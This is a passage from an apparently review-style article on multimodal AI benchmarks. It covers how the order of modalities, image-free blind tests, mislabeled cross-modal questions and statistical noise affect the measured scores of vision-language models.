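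The 19.6-point gap is probably an overestimate, because the test includes only questions that another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had answered correctly as text. Hua and colleagues got the same ranking of models when they rebuilt the test with GPT-5-mini instead, but this doesn't confirm the size of the gap. Models trained to reason at length lost 10.1 points, while the others lost 25.5. This fits the idea that models lose points because they skip reasoning, but asking the other models to reason step by step didn't reliably reduce their loss, possibly because prompting a model to reason works less well than training it to.

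### Clean tables and financial pages

Exact text added only 2.5 points for GPT-5.2 in TABVERSE, whereas transcriptions added 41 points for the newer GPT-5.4 on VELD-QA's financial tables. The newer model is unlikely to be worse at reading, so most of the difference probably comes from the material and the set-up.

TABVERSE's images are easy to read because each shows a single table in a standard layout, without surrounding text or scanning noise. When Ahsan and colleagues asked models to reproduce the tables from the HTML-based images, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.98 out of 1 for the cell contents and GPT-5.2 scored 0.97. Giving a model the exact text can add little if it already reads nearly every cell correctly. On VELD-QA's crowded pages, by contrast, the transcriptions saved GPT-5.4 from having to find the right table as well as read it.

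Other results fit this explanation. The gain on VELD-QA's academic tables was close to TABVERSE's, and the gain on lookups in Hamdi and colleagues' dental tables, about 14 points for Qwen3-VL-32B, lies in between. The models and questions differ across these experiments, so the order is only suggestive, but the gap seems to grow as the table becomes harder to find and read.

Models don't always do much worse with images of real documents than with text. On QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 scored 77.3% from page images and 51.9% from text. They had removed the questions that depend on tables or figures, which leaves mostly running prose. They also made images of only the relevant pages, so the two versions may not have contained the same amount of material. *How to Utilize Complementary Vision-Text Information for 2D Structure Understanding*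 (2026) reports the opposite result on QASPER, 65.9 for text and 63.5 for images, and text was ahead on 13 of its 15 long-document tasks. These results don't settle whether images help or hurt with prose, but neither suggests a penalty for images close to the 41 points on financial tables.

To find out what causes that penalty, researchers could keep the tables and questions the same and change one feature at a time, for example by placing the clean table on a crowded page, then shrinking the type, then scanning the page. *TableVista* (2026) does part of this by presenting tables as clean images, screen captures and simulated photographs. But its screen captures and photographs also contain the question, so a lower score could come from misreading either the table or the question.

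## Experiments that change how evidence is spread over modalities

A question that needs several sources usually needs them in a certain order. In the revenue-per-employee question about Tarn Engineering, the reader needs the paragraph about the fire first, because it identifies the division whose revenue and staff numbers to look up. If a recording described the fire and a paragraph gave the staff numbers, the question would be the same, but the model would have to start from speech and end in text. Researchers can test whether the order of modalities matters by moving each piece of evidence into a different modality while keeping the question and answer fixed.

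### One question in six orders

*OMHBench* (Kim, Bang and colleagues, 2026) has 1,024 questions, each in six versions. Each question uses three tables about the same ten companies, countries, cities or foods, and each table has facts that the other two lack. One table becomes a chart, one a written text such as an analyst's report, and one a recording with synthetic voices. The six versions cover every way to assign the three tables to these three forms. Letters replace the real names so that models can't answer from memory. Kim, Bang and colleagues first posted the work in August 2025 as *CMR-SPB* (2025), with a different set of questions, and revised it in April 2026.

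Here is an invented example with four companies, in which each column comes from a different table and the money is in millions of euros:

| Company | Cash | Debt | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 40 | 210 | 900 |
| L | 65 | 180 | 400 |
| M | 30 | 350 | 700 |
| N | 85 | 120 | 650 |

An example question asks how many staff work at the company whose debt is closest to that of the company with 65 million in cash. The model must find that L has 65 million in cash, that K's debt of 210 million is closest to L's 180 million, and that K has 900 staff. In the order speech, image, text, a recording gives the cash, a chart shows the debts and the text gives the staff numbers. In the order image, text, speech, the chart shows the cash, the text gives the debts and the recording gives the staff numbers. The steps stay the same, but the final number comes from speech instead of text.

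Half the questions form the Connect set, in which the model has to pick out the right entities, as in this example. These are the scores on it for Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the 13 models tested:

| Position of speech | Order | Accuracy | Order | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Speech, image, text | 97.5% | Speech, text, image | 98.4% |
| Middle | Image, speech, text | 75.4% | Text, speech, image | 75.0% |
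| Last | Image, text, speech | 60.2% | Text, image, speech | 63.5% |

Mean accuracy is 78.3%, and nearly all the variation around it depends on where speech comes in the order. Swapping text and image without moving speech changes accuracy by at most 3.3 points. Kim and colleagues conclude that the step from text or image into speech is weak, while steps out of speech are fairly robust. Both speech-first orders also include a step between chart and text, and Gemini 3 Flash answers about 98% of the questions in those orders correctly, so the 78.3% mean is not evidence of a general difficulty with combining text and images.

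Weaker models' scores vary more with the order of the modalities. Without extended reasoning, the open model Qwen3-Omni 30B scores 33.8% when the order is text, speech, image and 17.8% when it is image, speech, text.

### The Path Balance Score

The Path Balance Score is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in all six orders. Gemini 3 Flash scores 32.2% on Connect.

The score can't be higher than the accuracy in the hardest order, which is 60.2%. It would reach that ceiling if Gemini 3 Flash solved every question from its hardest order in the other five orders too. If failures in the six orders were independent of each other, the score would be the product of the six accuracies:

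0.975 × 0.984 × 0.754 × 0.750 × 0.602 × 0.635 = 0.207, or about 21%.

The actual score is higher than 21%, so the failures overlap somewhat, presumably because some questions are hard in any order. But the score is much closer to 21% than to 60%. Of the questions that Gemini 3 Flash solved in its hardest order, it failed 47% in at least one easier order.

A model can get a low Path Balance Score even if order has no effect. If it had a 78.3% chance of solving each question, whatever the order, it would score 0.783⁶, or 23%, so the score needs a repeat-run baseline, as REST does. The difference between the six accuracies is better evidence that order matters. Each accuracy is measured on 512 questions, far too many for chance to produce a gap between 98% and 60%.

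The two versions of *CMR-SPB* define the Path Balance Score differently, so their scores aren't comparable. One version divides mean accuracy by one plus the standard deviation across orders. Under that formula, a uniformly inaccurate model could outscore a more accurate one. When models had to answer without reasoning first, MiniCPM-o 2.6 scored 3.5 with a mean accuracy of 10.2%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 3.2 with 56.1%.

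### Why the speech is hard

The trouble with speech may come mostly from what the model has to do with the recording, rather than from moving between modalities. In the Connect questions, the first step finds the entity that matches a value given in the question, the middle step compares entities, and the last step reads off a value. When speech comes last, the model therefore always has to read a value from the recording and never has to search for one.

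In an example from the instructions for writing the recordings' scripts, a moderator first asks who is in charge of each figure, such as receivables, payables and cash, and three speakers answer in turn. The speakers then give numbers in random order without saying what they measure, so a listener can tell which figure is which only by recognising the voice.

If the speech comes first in the invented example, the model can search it for "65", which is in the question, and may not need to identify the speaker. If the speech comes last, the model encounters three numbers for company K and has to keep track of which speaker is in charge of staff. So the low scores could partly reflect poor voice recognition.

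The 2025 results fit this explanation. The scripts for *CMR-SPB* imitate ordinary earnings calls, podcasts and news reports, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, when told to reason in fixed steps, scored highest (98.7%) in the order text, image, speech, even though that order ends in speech. The comparison is imperfect because the middle step of those questions was different (it linked a company to its country), and the other order ending in speech was the model's worst, at 71.1%.

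Voice recognition can't be the whole problem for the weaker models. With extended reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scores 60.9% in the order speech, text, image and 4.7% in the order text, image, speech. If it found the right company 60% of the time and then picked one of the three numbers at random, it would score about 20%, well above 4.7%. Kim and colleagues report that models sometimes behave as if there were no recording. To separate these explanations, researchers could rerun the questions with speakers who name each figure as they give it.

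The order of the files in the prompt, as distinct from the order of the reasoning steps, can also have a large effect on accuracy. In *CMR-SPB*, the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-4 on questions that go from speech to image to text ranged from 47.5% to 80.7%, depending on the order of the three inputs. Kim and colleagues therefore shuffled the inputs in their main experiment.

### Rank changes and operations

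The position of the speech can also change which model comes out ahead. These are Connect scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro without extended reasoning and for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash with it, averaged over the two orders in each group:

| Accuracy (%) | Speech first | Speech in the middle | Speech last | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no extended reasoning | 67.2 | 54.3 | 39.8 | 53.8 |
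| Gemini 2.5 Flash, extended reasoning | 84.0 | 52.7 | 24.2 | 53.6 |

Flash would lead by 17 points on a benchmark that always started from speech, and Pro would lead by 16 points on one that always ended in speech. The published percentages for both models are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests that each order was tested with only 128 questions. Even so, differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

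Kim and colleagues also split the results by the operation a question requires. Ranking questions, which ask for the highest or lowest values, are the easiest. Comparisons with a single value are harder, followed by proximity questions like the one about K and L. Range questions, which ask what lies between two limits, are the hardest, perhaps because the model has to check both limits. Every question appears in all six orders, so an uneven mix of modalities can't explain these differences, although it could explain those in most of the published breakdowns.

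Arithmetic makes the task much harder. On the Reasoning set, which includes sums and means, Gemini 3 Flash's average accuracy is 49.4%, 29 points lower than on Connect. The gap between its best and worst orders is smaller on Reasoning, at 19 points compared with 38 on Connect.

### Benchmarks with one dominant order

Kim and colleagues found that earlier datasets mostly test a single order of modalities. MuMuQA, which asks about news photographs and articles, contains only questions that go from image to text. *FCMR* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2024), a finance benchmark by three of the same researchers, also contains only questions in that order. MultiModalQA has about twice as many questions that go from image to text as from text to image.

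To see whether this affects scores, they had a language model reverse questions from these datasets. For example, "What is the person in the blue suit in the image charged for?" became a question about the colour of the suit worn by the person charged with espionage. On balanced versions of the datasets, with half the questions original and half reversed, accuracy fell by up to 18%. If that figure is in percentage points, the reversed questions must have scored 36 points lower than the originals where the drop was largest, because they make up half of the balanced set.

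But reversing the order also changed the answer, from a criminal charge to a colour, and a model wrote the new questions. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop partly to models doing better from image to text and partly to the new questions being slightly harder. The harder questions may matter more. When the question and answer stay the same, as in *OMHBench*, swapping text and image hardly affects Gemini 3 Flash, although the weaker models are more sensitive to it.

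When one order of modalities dominates a benchmark, the overall score is weak evidence of how a model handles the others. A model could fail every question that goes from text to image and still score well on MuMuQA, because those questions have no weight in the total.

### The cost of crossing modalities

*OMHBench* compares the six orders with each other, but each of them uses all three modalities, so it can't show how much accuracy a model loses when it has to cross between modalities. *Compose and Fuse* (2025) comes closer by giving models chains of three facts, each leading to the next, either all in one modality or spread over text, image and audio. Spreading the facts lowered accuracy for every model, by up to 12.8% relative to text alone when the last fact was in text.

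Some of that loss may come from the difficulty of reading an image or listening to audio. But accuracy was also lower than on chains entirely in images, even though spreading those chains moved one fact from an image into text, which is usually easier for models. So difficulty with single facts probably doesn't explain the whole loss.

*SPARTA* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) uses only text and tables. It generates questions from databases of basketball, film and medical records, with some of the facts written out as prose, and tests two question-answering systems built on GPT-5. HProPro writes a program and runs it on the tables, while ODYSSEY links table cells and passages into a network that the model can follow.

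| F1 | Table only | Table and text |
|---|---|---|
| HProPro | 45.2 | 16.3 |
| ODYSSEY | 39.2 | 28.6 |

HProPro is 6 points ahead of ODYSSEY when all the evidence is in tables and 12 points behind when some of it is in text. A program can easily filter a table with thousands of rows, but prose has no columns to filter. Much of HProPro's 29-point drop therefore probably comes from its method rather than from GPT-5. ODYSSEY's drop of about 11 points may be closer to the effect of adding text, though the two sets of scores come from different questions.

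Park and colleagues also varied how the steps of a question fit together. Compared with questions that have a single nested condition, three separate conditions side by side lowered F1 by 25.2% for HProPro and 27.5% for ODYSSEY. Three conditions in a chain, each depending on the one before, lowered it by 47.2% and 49.9%. So "multi-hop" questions can differ a great deal in difficulty.

The order of difficulty among operations also varies between benchmarks. Ranking is the easiest operation in *OMHBench*, but among the analytical questions in *SPARTA*, HProPro scores lowest on those that require sorting, with an F1 of 21.4. An *OMHBench* chart shows ten entities, while *SPARTA*'s basketball tables average 3,280 rows.

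*FCMR* combines text, tables and charts. Each question lists three statements about companies, and the model has to identify exactly which are true, so guessing succeeds about 12% of the time. Each statement needs one source on the Easy level, two on Medium and all three on Hard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best multimodal model in the main comparison, scored 75.4% on Easy, 50.8% on Medium and 30.4% on Hard. OpenAI's o1, tested only on Hard, reached 43%. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may do much better.

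The scoring makes the drop look steeper than it is, because one mistake makes the whole answer count as wrong. Claude judged 65.7% of the individual statements on Hard correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The number of steps also rises with the number of sources, so comparing the three levels can't show which of them causes the difficulty.

Kim, Kim and Kim traced the models' reasoning on 40 Hard questions to find the cause. Claude and GPT-4o never searched the wrong modality. The most common failure was taking the wrong information from the right source. In a separate sample of Claude's errors, charts accounted for 75% on Easy questions and 54% on Hard questions, where mistakes with text and tables were more common.

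They also used software to convert the charts into text tables, which left the models with one fewer modality to combine. This lowered Claude's accuracy on Easy from 75.4% to 66.8%, so the conversion evidently lost some information. But on Hard it raised Claude's accuracy from 30.4% to 36.1% and GPT-4o's from 24.4% to 32.9%. For Claude, at least, the benefit of having fewer modalities to combine seems to have outweighed the errors in the converted tables on the hardest questions.

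## Experiments that take an input away

When a benchmark labels a question "image" or "cross-modal", someone has judged that a model needs the image, or several sources, to answer it. A blind test checks this judgement by asking the same questions without the image or document they refer to. If a model still gets many of them right, the score on those questions measures something besides reading images.

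However, guessing inflates blind scores on questions with few possible answers. A model that guesses whether Valves or Service employed more people, without seeing Tarn Engineering's page, will still be right half the time.

### High scores without images

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions from six benchmarks, three medical and three general. Each model received the questions once with the images or video frames and once without. The prompts stayed the same, so the runs without images or frames still included instructions to answer from an image.

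Asadi and colleagues define the mirage score as accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy without images. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the upper end.

They also fine-tuned a small text-only model, Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from the public training set of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with all the images removed. On a held-out test, this model beat every frontier model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

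A text-only model can't read X-rays, so it must have learned patterns in how people or software had written the questions and answer options. Its score is strong evidence against the test but weaker evidence about the frontier models, which scored lower and so evidently weren't exploiting these patterns as fully. The text-only model also had an advantage over the radiologists, because it had trained on 100,000 of the benchmark's questions and they hadn't studied them beforehand.

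### Correcting for chance

The mirage score ignores lucky guesses. Suppose a model scores 80% with images and 60% without on questions with four options. The raw ratio is 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75. But random guessing would already give 25%. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, and a guess succeeds with probability c, its accuracy is

A = k + (1 − k)c, so k = (A − c) ÷ (1 − c).

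In this example, the model's accuracy after correcting for guessing is 73% with images and 47% without. The corrected ratio is (60 − 25) ÷ (80 − 25) = 0.64.

The correction matters most when questions have few answer options. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes/no questions. A model that scores 70% with images and 50% without them, by guessing at random, would have a raw ratio of 0.71 and a corrected ratio of 0.

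Asadi and colleagues publish enough counts to correct the ratio for three models on three other benchmarks. MMMU-Pro has college-level questions with four options. MedXpertQA-MM (medical exams) and MicroVQA (microscopy) have five. Each cell shows the raw ratio and then the corrected one:

| | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 0.63 → 0.45 | 0.73 → 0.57 | 0.55 → 0.35 |
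| MedXpertQA-MM | 0.67 → 0.52 | 0.75 → 0.64 | 0.49 → 0.31 |
| MicroVQA | 0.71 → 0.57 | 0.71 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.25 |

Correcting for chance lowers every ratio, but the models' corrected scores without images are still between a quarter and nearly two thirds of their corrected scores with images. Chance alone therefore doesn't explain the finding.

Asadi and colleagues write that blind accuracy was larger than the accuracy gained from images in every case, but these counts give Gemini 3 Pro a blind accuracy of 32% on MicroVQA and a gain of 37 points from images. The counts come from a later part of the study, so they may belong to a different run.

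### Guessing and assuming an image

Models do worse when they are told that the image is missing. Asadi and colleagues reran three of the benchmarks on GPT-5.1, this time telling the model that the image had been removed and to take its best guess. Accuracy fell on all three. On MMMU-Pro, it was lower in 23 subjects, higher in five and equal in two.

They suggest that a model reasons cautiously from the question when it has to guess, but invents a plausible picture when it assumes an image, which draws on patterns it would otherwise not use. They acknowledge that they infer this from accuracy alone, and the inference rests on one model. The instruction to guess may simply have made GPT-5.1 reason less.

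The difference matters whatever its cause, because benchmark builders often use the guessing instruction to find and remove questions that don't need the image. This method probably misses some. MMMU-Pro had filtered out questions that text-only models could solve, yet GPT-5.1 answered 48% of the rest correctly without images, almost twice the chance rate.

Some of the blind accuracy may come from memorization. The prompts in the main experiment named the benchmark, and on the two benchmarks where Asadi and colleagues checked the effect of this, it raised Gemini 3 Pro's blind accuracy. This suggests the model had seen the questions, or others in the same style, during training.

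### What a correct blind answer shows

A model that answers a question correctly without the image didn't need it, but may still use the image when it has one, just as someone who remembers Tarn Engineering's staff numbers may still look at the chart. Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim that models never use images.

A model's scores with and without images limit how often the images could have turned a wrong answer into a right one. GPT-5.1 scored 47.9% on MMMU-Pro without images and 76.0% with them. Leaving aside random variation between runs, the images must have corrected its answer on at least 28% of the questions, the difference between the two scores. They can't have done so on more than 52%, the share it got wrong without them.

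*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to suspect that models sometimes ignore images, which is that ordinary training hardly penalises them for it. Training lowers a loss that is higher when the model assigns less probability to the correct answers. The best possible model that uses the image has a lower loss than the best one that ignores it, by the amount of information the image adds once the question is known. If the question leaves four equally likely answers, the image can add two bits. If the question already makes one of two answers 90% likely, the image can add less than half a bit, so learning to use the image lowers the loss very little.

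This shows that a model could succeed while ignoring images, but not that any model does. Another experiment by Ahmed and colleagues bears on whether models do ignore them. They gave 10 open models questions with a black image, a wrong image from the same field, or a wrong image from another field. The unmodified models answered as if they had valid evidence in 45 to 88% of cases. After training that included such images, with "decline" as the right response, the rate fell to 3 to 18%.

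On a separate benchmark, MMStar, the retrained model's accuracy with the correct images stayed within one point of the original's. So the model didn't need to keep answering without evidence in order to score well with evidence. It might still be checking only that the image is relevant and then answering from the text. The training also made one model wrongly decline between 3.5% and 25% of questions that came with the right image, across four runs.

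How much the image matters depends on the field. Across Ahmed and colleagues' ten domains, which include chest X-rays, documents and video, adding the image raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 points. An overall score hides that range, whether models are tested with the image or without it.

### Removing the questions that models answer blind

To address high blind scores, Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, which removes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. When they compared three models, it removed about three quarters of each benchmark.

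Much of that loss would happen even if the text contained no clues to the answers. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75³ = 58% of the questions. With five options, the figure is 49%. B-Clean therefore removes many questions that do need the image.

The questions that remain aren't a fair sample either. On the cleaned MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scores 15.4% with images, below the 20% expected from guessing. All three models had got these questions wrong from the text alone, so the set probably has an unusual number of questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer. Questions with an incorrect reference answer would also tend to remain, because models rarely match that answer.

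Cleaning changed the models' ranking on two of the three benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues infer that non-visual answers had inflated the original rankings. But both changes could easily be chance, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's new lead over GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro is about five questions out of 428, and GPT-5.1's new lead on MedXpertQA-MM is about ten out of 514.

### Benchmarks where blind scores are low

Other benchmarks are much harder to answer without the image. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) has 522 annotator-written tasks about things that people infer at a glance from a picture or video, such as whether a car would fit into a gap. Models answer in their own words, and a grader checks the answer against a list of required points. GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them. Without them, it passed only four tasks in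 all three attempts.

The few questions answered correctly without the media mostly had two possible answers. Two-way chart questions probably raised the question-only scores in VELD-QA in a similar way. Without the media, GPT-6 Astra scored 2.4% on image tasks and 11.7% on video tasks, so its drop on images is larger than its overall drop.

The answer format seems to explain much of the contrast with Mirage. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) took 540 images and their questions from 21 public benchmarks. Six open models correctly answered 40 to 69% of the original questions with the image and 5 to 9% without it. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so either the models had no options to choose from or they often declined to answer. The models were also small, so they had less knowledge to guess from than the frontier models in Mirage.

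In *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 28 models on the same 1,116 questions about laboratory data, with and without the images. Every model did worse without the images, by 14.5 points on average. This consistency is good evidence that the images matter.

But 14.5 points is a modest drop from a low starting point. The published group averages imply a mean accuracy of about 35.5% with images and about 21% without. The average model kept roughly 59% of its accuracy, even though the benchmark's reviewers had removed or rewritten questions they found answerable from the text alone. Correcting this ratio for chance would require more detail, because the benchmark mixes multiple choice with short and numerical answers.

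Only 9.2% of the blind responses cited a lack of visual evidence and withheld an answer. Han and colleagues note that the models were prompted to answer, so failing to mention the missing image doesn't prove that a model hallucinated one. They also warn that some of the paired runs used slightly different versions of the input, so the size of the drop is less certain than its direction.

### Taking away the question

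Researchers usually remove the image and keep the question. *Multi-modal Data Spectrum* (Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues, 2025) also tests the reverse, on 23 multiple-choice benchmarks. One run replaced each image with a random one from the same benchmark, another kept the image and replaced the question, and a third replaced both as a chance baseline. The main results come from a majority vote of three open models with 8, 13 and 34 billion parameters.

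On MMBench, a general test of visual abilities, the models scored 41 points above the random baseline when given the right image and the wrong question. This can happen because the answer options help a model guess the answer from the image alone. For example, if a picture shows a clownfish in an anemone and only one option describes a relationship between two species, a model can pick that option without knowing the question.

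Text shortcuts were common as well. When given the right question and the wrong image, the models beat the baseline by 35 points on AI2D (science diagrams), 26 on GQA (everyday scenes), 17.5 on ScienceQA and 11 on MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro. Madaan and colleagues argue that benchmark designers who tried to remove text shortcuts often introduced image shortcuts because they weren't checking for those.

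Only four of the 23 datasets clearly required both the image and the question. Two of these, POPE and MME, pair yes/no questions that have opposite answers for the same image. A model that doesn't use the question will get one of each pair wrong, and so will a model that doesn't use the image and always answers yes.

Even these results hide differences between groups of questions. On questions about COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the models' overall score without the right image was barely above chance, so it counts among the four, but they still did much better than chance on its questions about the relative location of objects. On ScienceQA, models could get most of their accuracy on questions for the oldest pupils, grades 10 to 12, from the text alone.

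Madaan and colleagues swapped images rather than blanking them because a blank image is unlike anything a model normally receives and might cause erratic behaviour. But a wrong image can mislead a model that would have answered correctly from the text, so the text-only scores may be too low. Most of the models they tested are from 2024, although a check on four benchmarks found similar shortcuts in newer ones, including Qwen3-VL.

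These runs test whether a model needs both the picture and the question, but not whether it needs two kinds of evidence. Testing that for the revenue-per-employee question about Tarn Engineering would require separate runs: one without the paragraph, one without the table and one without the chart.

### Estimating from results what a question needs

Researchers can use models' answers, rather than a question's label, to infer how far the question needs both inputs. In *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory*, Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 24 models under four conditions: image and question text, image only, question text only, and neither.

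Suppose models get a question right 25% of the time with neither of its two inputs, 30% with either one alone and 80% with both. Each input alone adds 5 points, so if they helped independently, both together would give 35%. The other 45 points come from combining them.

Uebayashi and colleagues do this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, and predicts the chance of a correct answer from the two. In their version, a model's ability is

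θ = θ_base + vθ_image + tθ_text + vtθ_cross,

where v is 1 if the image is present and 0 if not, and t does the same for the text. The last term counts only when both are present. The difficulty of each question has matching parts, which show how much easier each input makes it.

To test the method, they swapped images or texts to create bad questions and mixed these in until they made up half of each benchmark. Using 10% of the questions, the method nearly reproduced the original ranking of the models, and it selected less than half as many bad questions as earlier methods did. However, a swapped image is an obvious fault. Real labelling errors, such as those that arise when a fact appears in both a table and a paragraph, may be harder to detect.

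### Audits of cross-modal labels

Reading the questions is slower but catches such errors. Park and colleagues, who built SPARTA, checked 100 random questions from each of four older datasets that combine tables with text. In HybridQA, 21 of the 100 questions had an error, even though reviewers had screened the dataset for "fake" hybrid questions. For 11 of these, the table and the passage contained the same fact, so one source was enough.

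The other three datasets are about financial reports. Converted from percentages into questions, the audit found:

| Errors per 100 questions | One source is enough | Incomplete or wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| HybridQA | 11 | 10 |
| TAT-QA | 29 | 1 |
| FinQA | 7 | 10 |
| MultiHiertt | 4 | 22 |

These figures are rough because they come from samples of 100. The true share of redundant questions in HybridQA could plausibly be from 6 to 19%. The paper also gives two different error totals for FinQA, 17 in one table and 27 in another. Park and colleagues had an interest in finding errors, since they were introducing a competing benchmark, for which they report none. But the difference between 29 redundant questions in TAT-QA and four in MultiHiertt is too large to be chance, so the label "cross-modal" is more reliable in some datasets than in others.

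### Captions that contain the answer

Similarly, a question about a figure can be answerable without the figure. If the text below Tarn Engineering's bar chart said that Valves had the second-largest workforce, nobody would need to compare the bars.

Jonah, Akinseloyin and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG*, measured this on scientific pages. A language model wrote 35 figure questions from captions and another 35 from the images. Of the 34 caption-question answers the researchers could check, 25 appeared word for word in the caption. None of the answers to the image questions did. Four inexpensive models given only text scored 14 to 20% on the caption questions and 0% on the image questions.

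With images, the same models scored 26 to 37% on the caption questions and 6 to 11% on the image questions. Leaked answers are probably not the only cause of the difference. Two thirds of the image questions ask for the value in a table cell, while only one caption question does, and small values are hard to read from a picture. GPT-4o wrote the captions used here, so the papers' printed captions may leak more answers or fewer.

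Writing questions from the image doesn't guarantee that they require it, either. Of 35 questions written this way in a second collection, five had answers in the caption and four had answers elsewhere in the paper's text. Text-only models still got two or three of the remaining 26 right, perhaps because the papers were in their training data. All these sets are small, but checking the surrounding text for the answer takes little effort, and Jonah and colleagues recommend doing it for every question labelled as visual.

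### How wrong labels distort a breakdown

Questions labeled cross-modal that need only one source make a cross-modal weakness look smaller than it is. Suppose these questions are a share m of the cross-modal set, and models find them as easy as other single-source questions. The measured gap is then 1 − m times the true gap. A true gap of 20 points would appear as 17.8 with HybridQA's 11% and as 14.2 with TAT-QA's 29%.

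Wrong reference answers, by contrast, can lower a model's score. If 22% of the answers in one stratum are incomplete or wrong, as in the MultiHiertt sample, even a perfect model could lose up to 22 points there. The model would then look weaker on that stratum than on one with correct reference answers.

Modality labels can also lead to the wrong model being ranked first. Suppose 40% of the questions in an "image" stratum can be answered from the text alone. Model A gets 95% of those right and 50% of the questions that need the image. Model B gets 80% and 58%. A scores 68.0% on the stratum and B scores 66.8%, although B is better at reading images. Running the models without the images would help to correct this. If each model does as well on the text-answerable questions as it did with the images and, ignoring lucky guesses, fails all the others, A scores 38% and B scores 32%. The images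 then add 30 points for A and 34.8 for B.

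## Statistical evidence on when a gap is real and a breakdown worth having

Most benchmarks come with a breakdown. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, records scores for subsets of questions in 363 of 454 entries. A critic could argue that most of these scores aren't worth publishing, because they differ only by chance or repeat what the total already shows. Specialists in educational testing have good evidence that this is true of the subscores on many exams.

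### Gaps that chance can produce

A benchmark's questions are a sample of those its builders could have written, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, uses this idea to work out how far to trust a score. The standard error measures how far a score typically lands from the value it would have with unlimited questions. For a score p on n questions marked right or wrong,

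standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

For a model that scores 60% on a subset of 128 questions, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 128), or 4.3 points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, about 8.5 points either way.

The gap between two strata is noisier than either score alone, because both scores vary. If each stratum has 128 questions and a score near 60%, the standard error of the gap is √(4.3² + 4.3²) = 6.1 points, and the 95% margin of error is about 12 points. A model that scores 66% on tables and 55% on charts could therefore be equally good at both.

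Testing many strata makes false alarms likely. Suppose a model is equally good at 20 kinds of question, and a researcher tests each kind for a difference at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Researchers also like to discuss the best and worst strata. With 128 questions in each stratum and a true score of 60% everywhere, the best and worst of the 20 will on average be about 16 points apart, which readers could mistake for real strengths and weaknesses.

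These calculations assume that questions are independent, but benchmark questions often come in clusters, such as several questions about one document. A model that misreads the document may get all of them wrong. Miller's clustered standard error accounts for this by including how much scores within a cluster vary together. For Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the simple formula. The difference was smaller on RACE-H, another reading test, at 0.51 compared with 0.46.

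Document benchmarks are exposed to this problem because they can have many questions about the same document. If every cluster has m questions and scores within a cluster have correlation ρ, the squared standard error grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. BRIDGE has about 45 questions per paper, so even a correlation of 0.05 would make its overall standard error about 1.8 times as large. Its smallest groups, such as Qwen's 102 comparative answers, are noisy even without this adjustment.

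### Subscores that add nothing to the total

Testing specialists call the score on part of an exam a subscore. *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value* (Feinberg and Wainer, 2014) gives two reasons not to report one: it may be too unreliable to believe, or it may contain no information beyond the total. *When Can Subscores Have Value?* (Haberman, 2005 report; 2008 journal article) proposed guidelines that cover both problems.

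The aim is to estimate the true subscore, the average a person would get over many equivalent versions of that part of the exam. One estimate shrinks the observed subscore towards the group's mean:

estimate = mean subscore + r × (subscore − mean subscore).

Here r is the subscore's reliability, the share of the variation between people's subscores that comes from real differences and not from luck. The rival estimate ignores the subscore and uses only the total:

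estimate = mean subscore + c × (total − mean total),

where c depends on how closely the subscore and total are related. By Haberman's criterion, a subscore has added value only if its own estimate has the smaller mean squared error. That happens when

r > ρ² × R,

where ρ is the correlation between the true subscore and the true total, and R is the reliability of the total.

Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, work through an example with an invented candidate and data from a real exam for primary school teachers. The exam has four parts of 30 questions each. The candidate gets 12 in mathematics, where the mean is 19.4, and 75 in total, where the mean is 78.6. With r = 0.85 and c = 0.31, the estimates of the true mathematics score are:

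- From the subscore: 19.4 + 0.85 × (12 − 19.4) = 13.1
- From the total: 19.4 + 0.31 × (75 − 78.6) = 18.3
- From both, with weights of 0.62 and 0.11: 19.4 + 0.62 × (12 − 19.4) + 0.11 × (75 − 78.6) = 14.4

The raw score of 12 is probably too low, because bad luck usually contributes to an unusually bad result. But the total doesn't reflect most of the candidate's weakness in mathematics.

Mathematics meets the criterion, with 0.85 on the left side and 0.76 on the right, but the other three subjects do not. In science the figures are 0.72 and 0.79, so the score on all 120 questions predicts a candidate's true science score better than the score on the 30 science questions does.

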